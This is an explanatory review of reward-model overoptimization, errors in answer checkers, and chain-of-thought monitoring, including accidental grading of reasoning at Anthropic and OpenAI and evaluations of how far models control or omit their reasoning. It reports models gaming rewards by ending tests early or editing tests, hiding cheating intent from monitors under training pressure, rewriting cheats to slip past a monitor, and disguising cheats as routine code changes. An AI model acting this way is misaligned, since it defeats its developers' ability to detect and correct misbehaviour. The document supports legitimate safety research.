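Because measuring this effect with human judges would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

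To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average of ln(p_new/p_old) over the new model's outputs, where p_old and p_new are an output's probabilities before and after. If nothing has changed, it is 0. If the model stops writing half of its outputs and writes the others twice as often, it is ln 2, or 0.69. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

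- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-n selection, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

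For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. The table also lists the gold score, calculated with made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
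| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, generating 1,000 answers instead of 147 would take almost seven times as much compute and give a slightly worse result, though the reward model's score would be higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of optimization in both methods. They also warned that the formulas might fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which the models they tested could not do.

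Some newer methods train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem and that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results.

### Scores for unfamiliar answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on pairs of summaries of English texts. In 72.3% of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred. Translating the original texts into French, Spanish or German lowered this to 70.3%, while translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%. Translating the summaries also widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points.

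The researchers then changed random words in the summaries. After a few changes, the reward model's accuracy fell more than its confidence, so it was overconfident. After many changes, its confidence fell too. Optimization changes the answers, not the prompts, and changes them only slightly at first, so it probably passes through the range where the reward model is most overconfident.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, not just the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested one on 224 science and maths questions from exams newer than its training data. The model still selected better solutions than either a reward model that scores whole answers or a majority vote, although the paper describes the shift from the training data as modest.

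Reasoning models are a bigger change, because they write long texts with doubts and self-corrections before they answer. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write five possible continuations at every step, and kept the one that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored highest. This raised accuracy for all four standard maths models on all three benchmarks, but lowered it for the three reasoning models in eight of nine comparisons. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 34% to 30% on one benchmark.

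The exception was a reasoning model based on Llama, whose score rose from 24% to 41.5% on a set of olympiad problems. This improvement conflicts with the paper's summary that such guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models.

To look for a cause, Dontsov and colleagues identified 50 features inside the reward model that responded mainly to reasoning models' text. Forty of them responded to formatting, such as spacing and special characters, rather than to mathematics. This supports the view that the text was unlike the reward model's training data, but the researchers could not examine that data and tested only one reward model. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) argue that restructuring a solution without changing its final answer can change how well process scores reflect correctness.

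### Training against a process reward model

Choosing among five continuations is a fairly weak search. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) went further by using process reward models as the only reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. With a Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

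When researchers trained a language model with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the reward model, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and the language model's accuracy fell to zero. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is designed to detect the first wrong step in a solution, so the researchers used the score of the worst step as the reward. The language model learned to write only a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because it contains no mistake.

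Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the gain with the Skywork model came from style. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score fell to 0.472. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing but did not reflect correct answers either.

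An ordinary test would have given little warning, because rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. But the problems were probably too hard for such a small language model, which left it few legitimate ways to get a high score. A stronger language model might have exploited the reward model less.

### Larger models as judges

There is little public evidence about the largest reward models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic rewards and found that the language models trained in those studies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger trained models, up to that size, exploited errors in their reward less often, but the largest still did so at a rate of 11.9% with the better of two reward designs.

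General-purpose language models can also act as judges by comparing two answers and explaining their choice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for a correct choice 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% of the time. A judge choosing between two answers can easily be right for a bad reason, and that reason may not work for the next pair. Newer models may do better.

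Judges can also accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi report tests with responses such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6% of them and Llama-3-70B accepted 81%.

### Programs that check answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the submitted code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Many researchers assumed that such rewards were hard to exploit, and Gupta and Joshi cite one method whose developers called exact matching unhackable.

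When programs that compare answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains that fixed rules have trouble recognising correct answers that are expressed differently, such as a duration given in another unit. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers in that study recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

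Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and submitted them to four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end, caused 93% of one checker's failures. Another checker could not process 13% of the rewritten answers but accepted all the rest. It also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, because it was programmed to allow an error of one part in 10,000.

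*TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that rechecks answers rejected by rule-based checks. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers in that study were correct. Rechecking raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6% longer. The study did not report how many wrong answers the added model accepted.

Software tests are more likely to accept wrong answers. In one study in the survey, an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

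### Errors that training can exploit

Suppose a checker makes random mistakes, accepting a share f of wrong answers and rejecting a share m of correct ones. A correct answer earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − f − m.

If f is 10% and m is 30%, J is 0.6. In theory, training still moves in the right direction but more slowly. If J is zero, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

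Training can tolerate many random errors in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. The language model still scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

Errors that follow a pattern can be far more damaging. In another experiment, researchers made a checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. A rare error can do more harm than a common one if the language model can produce the trigger at any time. Xin's off-by-one error also follows a pattern, but it is probably hard to exploit because a model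 must first get very close to the right answer.

Models also adapt to wrong rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

Developers can collect new labels on the language model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. In a 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepted and trained the judge to reject them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

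The labels may also be needed very often. In the experiments with planted triggers, researchers replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at some steps. Doing this every ten steps helped where progress had stalled, but preventing a collapse required doing it every second step. Even then, the language model kept producing the trigger.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of relabelling from their formula. Suppose developers relabel k times, and the language model moves a distance of d/k in each round. If α and β stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

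d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Four rounds therefore give 1.39βd more than one round, and sixteen give 2.77βd more, so the benefit grows slowly. The calculation leaves out any reduction in ordinary random errors and assumes that the labels are right. Labels can be wrong, as with a robot hand mentioned by Gao and colleagues that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

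### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A *KL penalty* subtracts from the reward a multiple of the language model's divergence from its starting point. This keeps the model close to that starting point, where the reward model is usually more reliable.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far developers can safely let a model move. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At the best choice of n, the gain in gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

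Their theory explains the slow growth. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. The gain is also at most √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the allowed divergence. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to ln M, since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization. They have not tested this rule with human preferences or full reinforcement learning.

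Penalizing a policy for diverging from its starting model does not make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score (the score from a reward model standing in for human judgment) at a given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They note that this result may depend on the training settings.

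Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, suppose an error of t points has a probability of about 1/t². The original language model then produces an output with an error of a million points once in a trillion outputs. A new model produces one once in a thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 1,000 points, but the divergence is only about

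0.001 × ln(10⁻³/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02.

The quality of the trained model's outputs has hardly changed. Training could raise the average score without limit by exploiting even larger and rarer errors in the reward model, while the divergence shrank towards zero, so a divergence penalty of any fixed strength would fail.

This strategy is not worthwhile when errors follow a bell curve. An error of t standard deviations has a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so making it common requires a divergence of about t²/2 for a gain of t. Each additional unit of gain requires more divergence than the last, so small improvements across many outputs are the better choice.

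Kwa and colleagues measured some reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, but they warn that future rewards may differ. Light tails also rule out only this kind of failure. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, scores could not exceed 1, and training still raised them without producing correct answers.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Averaging several reward models, called an *ensemble*, cancels errors that the models do not share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

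n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between judges, ρ, is about 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 2.3. More complex ways of combining judges have given mixed results, and the survey found no tests of them during reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of errors.

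Combining reward models with different weaknesses should help more. For example, Skywork's process reward model gave high scores to elaborate but wrong solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave high scores to an announcement with no content. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the score of answers on which the ensemble disagrees. Suppose three reward models score one answer 4, 4 and 4, and another answer 1, 5 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 5, but its standard deviation is 3.3. Subtracting this leaves 1.7, so the first answer now ranks higher with its score of 4. But if all three models wrongly give an empty answer a score of 8, they don't disagree, so the penalty is zero. Theoretical work that Aouad and colleagues cite similarly shows that cautious scoring can succeed where ordinary scoring fails, provided the training comparisons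 cover the relevant answers.

A single reward model can also provide a measure of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues compare its internal representation of an answer with those of labelled examples, and treat a large distance as a sign of low confidence. They report that using this measure improved the language models they trained. LeVine and colleagues tried a simpler out-of-distribution detector based only on the reward model's scores. It had an AUC of 0.73 for translated summaries, so it would miss many unfamiliar answers or raise many false alarms.

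### Stopping when a held-out judge disagrees

Developers can also track progress with a second judge whose scores aren't used for training, and stop if those scores start to fall while the training reward keeps rising. Gupta and Joshi describe two experiments in which the reward diverged from a trusted measure of correctness, after about 250 training steps in one and 450 in the other. If the warning comes late, developers can return to a version of the model saved before the divergence.

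Training runs still have to be checked often. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, and most of these settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. A good early result may not last either. A language model that could alter the program grading it sometimes tried to cheat and failed, went back to solving the tasks, and later succeeded at cheating.

The held-out judge also has to make different mistakes from the reward model. In one study, researchers trained language models against judges that reason before they decide. The models' outputs also fooled the separate gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Developers who repeatedly use the held-out judge to choose between training runs start to optimize against it too.

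Having people or a trusted checker grade a random sample of current outputs gives a more direct warning. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately on the trained model's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. A checker that works well at the start may become less reliable as the language model improves. The share of wrong answers that one checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

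## Reasoning text that was graded by mistake

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a second model that reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. For example, a model may write that it could make a checking function always return "true", even if that cheat would be hard to spot in the finished code. These monitors are an important way to catch misbehaviour, but like held-out judges, they are useful only while developers keep them out of training.

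One assumption behind monitoring a model's reasoning is that training did not reward the reasoning for looking good. If it did, innocent reasoning could mean either that the model has no bad intentions or that it has learned not to write them down. Reading more of the reasoning cannot show which is true, so the evidence has to come mainly from the developer's training records. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a public document about the model's testing, stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

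### What happens when training rewards innocent reasoning

The main evidence for this practice comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. The reasoning model had learned to pass without solving the task, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that caused tests to be skipped. Both tricks leave recognisable phrases in the code, so the researchers could count them afterwards with a text search.

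A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cheats, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The gap was wider when the model cheated by ending the program early, with the monitors catching 40% and 93% respectively. These figures cover two simple and very common cheats, and nobody knows how many rarer ones the monitor missed.

The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests but had been told not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed as submitted but failed after they undid the edits. This time the monitor read only the reasoning. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model openly wrote that it would cheat, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

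Next, they changed the reward so that the model also had to avoid being flagged. The model cheated less and solved more tasks properly, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning about which files to look at and what to double-check, and then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

Early in training, this pressure only helped, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have a better model. But to find that moment, the developer needs a count of cheating that does not depend on the monitor. The researchers had one because they had planted the opportunity to cheat, and developers seldom have one for real misbehaviour. The cheats were also simple enough to carry out without written planning. Baker and colleagues expect more complicated ones to be harder to hide, at least for now. Their experiment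 shows that strong, direct pressure can hide a model's intent, but not how much weak or accidental pressure would do the same.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a related test of the monitor Anthropic uses during training. Anthropic took records of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. After a single rewrite, every cheat still looked suspicious enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could learn from the monitor's reasoning, it brought about 40% of the cheats below that level of suspicion.

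### Reward code that could see the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks, called *episodes*, and a program scores each one. In the same update, published in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the scoring included a reward model, which might have given higher scores to reasoning that looked good. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

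Anthropic had made this kind of error before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that the smaller error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to change its process so that the reasoning could not be exposed again.

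Anthropic later found more leaks, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the figures and added newer models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's admission that it had repeatedly believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found more. The new estimate was 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Webull, an investment platform, describes the 2.7% figure as a lower bound and reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

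### How cheap a check would have been

The simplest check is to pick random episodes and read exactly what the scoring code received. If a share p of episodes has the fault, n random samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 8% and n at 100, this is about 0.02%, so the check would almost certainly have found the larger error. If only 0.01% of episodes have the fault, 100 samples find it about 1% of the time.

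Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and about two person-weeks to build a process that would catch such faults fairly reliably before training. The August figures make the first estimate look optimistic for Opus 4.6:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples find the fault |
|---|---|---|
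| Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction p of episodes, you need to sample about 3/p episodes. A fault in 0.2% of episodes requires 1,500 samples, which a person could still check, but one in 0.01% requires 30,000, which calls for a program. Sampling by task can be more efficient. Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic write their own training tasks and that any of them could make this mistake. If the fault is in a task's code and affects every attempt at that task, one sample from each task will find it, however rarely the task comes up.

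The people who read the samples also need to know that the reasoning should not be there. Redwood suspects that poor communication about this may have been part of the problem. It also recommends looking especially closely at the end of training, when a few samples may have more influence on the finished model.

Redwood also proposes a stronger test that a program can run on a large scale. The program changes only the reasoning text in a finished episode, then scores the episode again. The score should stay the same, because the actions and the answer have not changed. Some scoring programs give slightly different results each time, so the tester first has to measure this variation. If an episode scores between 0.78 and 0.82 on repeated runs but 0.6 with different reasoning, the scoring code must have used the reasoning.

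This test measures whether the reasoning affects the reward, which is what matters for training. But it can miss a scorer that receives the reasoning and is seldom affected by it. Reading the scorer's input would reveal that exposure immediately, so the two checks work best together. Developers can run both before training begins, in time to correct the code, though Redwood notes that they may not yet have a representative sample of the tasks.

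### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI found a similar fault in 2026, when it scanned earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect training on the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan showed that some of the language models that graded episodes could read the reasoning of the models in training. The models trained with these graders included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

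OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing, and concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, all but one of which used more affected samples than any released model had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

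Redwood, which saw a draft and persuaded OpenAI to add missing details, mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect.

OpenAI found that graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If those two disagree 3% of the time, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. That extra disagreement would affect 1% of 1.5% of the episodes, or 0.015% of the training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, so 0.015% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly such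 pressure damages monitorability.

The monitorability measure could also miss a narrow change. Suppose that in one of every thousand affected episodes, the model wrote that it wanted to gain power, and the grader lowered the reward only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop writing about wanting power while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements, or other worrying ones, at perhaps 3%.

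The reward-change test might have missed OpenAI's mistake because the graders' scores hardly depended on the reasoning. The test would have been more likely to detect it if the altered text had contained something a grader was likely to penalize, such as a stated plan to cheat.

### How much depended on the monitor

Anthropic's safety argument had relied little on the chain of thought. In April, the company wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text fully and accurately shows how the model reasons, and that reading this text is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. Its argument also relied on other evidence, including tests of the model's behaviour and monitoring of its use inside the company. Redwood accepts this and does not treat the leaks as typical of the care Anthropic takes with the more central parts of its safety plan.

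Part of the argument still depended on the chain of thought. Anthropic reasoned that a model with harmful goals would probably reveal them, because models are bad at keeping secrets in their reasoning. It measured this with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In April, Anthropic considered it plausible that the leak had affected this ability. By August, thezvi reports, it believed the leaks had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become a less faithful account of how the model reached its answers.

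Accidental grading may also be a fairly small part of the problem. Training that rewards only a model's final answers can also change the style of its reasoning. In Redwood's article on Anthropic, one author guesses that Claude models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but that accidental grading is not the main cause. A developer could therefore prevent every such accident and still have a weaker monitor than it expected.

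Both companies disclosed their faults, and Redwood praised them for it. Without the disclosures, outsiders would have had almost no way to learn that the assumption had failed.

### Evidence that is lost

After such training, nobody can recover what the model would have written without it. Correcting the code protects later training but does not restore the value of the affected model's reasoning as evidence. Suppose developers think there is a 2% chance that a model has harmful goals before they read any of its reasoning. If a model with such goals has a 90% chance of mentioning them somewhere, finding no mention lowers the developers' estimate to 0.2%. If training has reduced that 90% to 10%, finding no mention lowers the estimate only to 1.8%. The developers read the same innocent text in both cases and may not know which calculation applies.

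The monitor may still catch harmful actions that are too complicated for the model to carry out without written reasoning. Redwood Research therefore expects accidental grading to interfere less with detecting harmful actions than with finding harmful goals. The training may have removed occasional mentions of such goals, which would have given researchers valuable early evidence.

Retraining the model without the fault would show what its reasoning might have looked like, but retraining a large model is expensive, and the new model would not be exactly the same. The effects can also spread to later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on text written by older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI sometimes does the same. A later model may therefore learn to leave things out of its reasoning even if no grader reads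 it.

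## Monitors of reasoning when models need to write less of it

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on a second assumption, that the model can't do anything difficult without writing its reasoning down. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it solves long problems by writing intermediate results and reading them back, much as people use paper for long division. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out without writing, some of it should appear in the text, where a monitor can find it.

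Accidental grading has a specific cause that developers can find and correct. But as models improve, they gradually need to write out less of their reasoning, because a better model can do more within the calculations for each token. A test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, so developers have to repeat the test for every new model.

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that monitorability may be fragile, and said developers should consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests, publish the results in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

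### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, or task settings. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
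- *Process* tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests use a property of the result that researchers can check reliably, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, called *g-mean²*, is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of the other cases that it leaves unflagged. If a monitor flags 80% of the runs in which a hint influenced the answer and leaves 90% of the rest unflagged, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

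A good score does not mean that most alarms are right, because false alarms can still far outnumber correct ones when misbehaviour is rare.

Intervention tests can also be noisy. If a model chooses answer B 30% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one, the hint clearly affects its choice, but nobody can tell which of the B answers the hint caused. If a hint changes only a few answers, random variation can hide its effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to such cases.

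In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only the model's actions and final answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Scores were very low on one test, which measured whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. Monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might reduce monitorability.

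The tests stand in for misbehaviour in real use, and OpenAI lists several ways they could mislead. Each test covers only one property, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. A well-behaved model also gives researchers few examples of misbehaviour to detect. The results also depend on the monitor, because a more capable one extracts more information from the same text. A developer who upgraded the monitor and the model together could therefore miss a decline in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

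### Answers without written steps

A more direct test of the assumption is to stop a model from writing any reasoning and see how hard a problem it can still solve. The problem should call for an immediate short answer, such as a number, so that the model cannot reason in the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, did this with maths problems. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the test solved problems rated above about 6 minutes, according to the same report.

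Such a figure suggests where a monitor of reasoning stops being reliable. Suppose a harmful plan takes as much working out as a 20-minute maths problem. A model that can solve only 6-minute problems without writing out its reasoning would have to write part of the plan down, but one that can solve 40-minute problems this way might not.

The comparison is rough, because skill at maths may not carry over to other tasks. Sabotaging a software project, for example, takes many actions, and the model has to respond to what it finds. The test also measures what a model can do when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning, and the same model may still write it out when it can.

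### Control over the written reasoning

Even a model that needs to write out its reasoning may be able to control what it writes. OpenAI measures this with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lower-case letters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The similar length matters because longer texts are harder to control, so a model that merely wrote less would otherwise seem to have more control.

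In one example, the models had to alternate upper- and lower-case letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the instruction and then broke it, but Astra followed it from the start. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and then answered correctly. That description would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached its answer.

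This kind of control is only a stand-in for the ability to hide a bad intention, and OpenAI calls the tasks "practical proxies". A monitor can still follow an argument written in alternating upper and lower case, and a model that omits things when told to may never do so unprompted. OpenAI also found that prompts optimised to increase control worked poorly on new types of instruction.

AISI's version is closer to the real concern because its models had to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out in this way in ordinary use.

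A model can also be released before anyone has a test for how well it controls its reasoning. In an October forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) wrote that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the CoT-Control test did not exist yet.

### Less evidence in Astra's reasoning

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. Monitors that read only the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the actions, did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. Monitors that read only the actions and final answers did better on Astra. This was a real improvement in two of the environments, because Astra's answers mentioned more often that it had used a hint.

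Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less, sometimes nothing or almost nothing. In three environments, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

The length of a model's reasoning can by itself make a large difference to how much misbehaviour a monitor catches. Suppose that, for each of two models, a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and 40% when it is short. If the first model writes long reasoning 80% of the time, the monitor catches 72% of its misbehaviour. If the second does so only 30% of the time, the monitor catches 52%. Comparing the models at equal lengths would show no difference, but a company using the second would still miss almost half of that model's misbehaviour.

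In two environments, Astra's reasoning remained less informative even when it was longer. In one, a health test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter reasoning often described a cheat as normal reorganisation of the code, while Sol's more openly described it as a way around the rules. OpenAI did not think this was necessarily deliberate.

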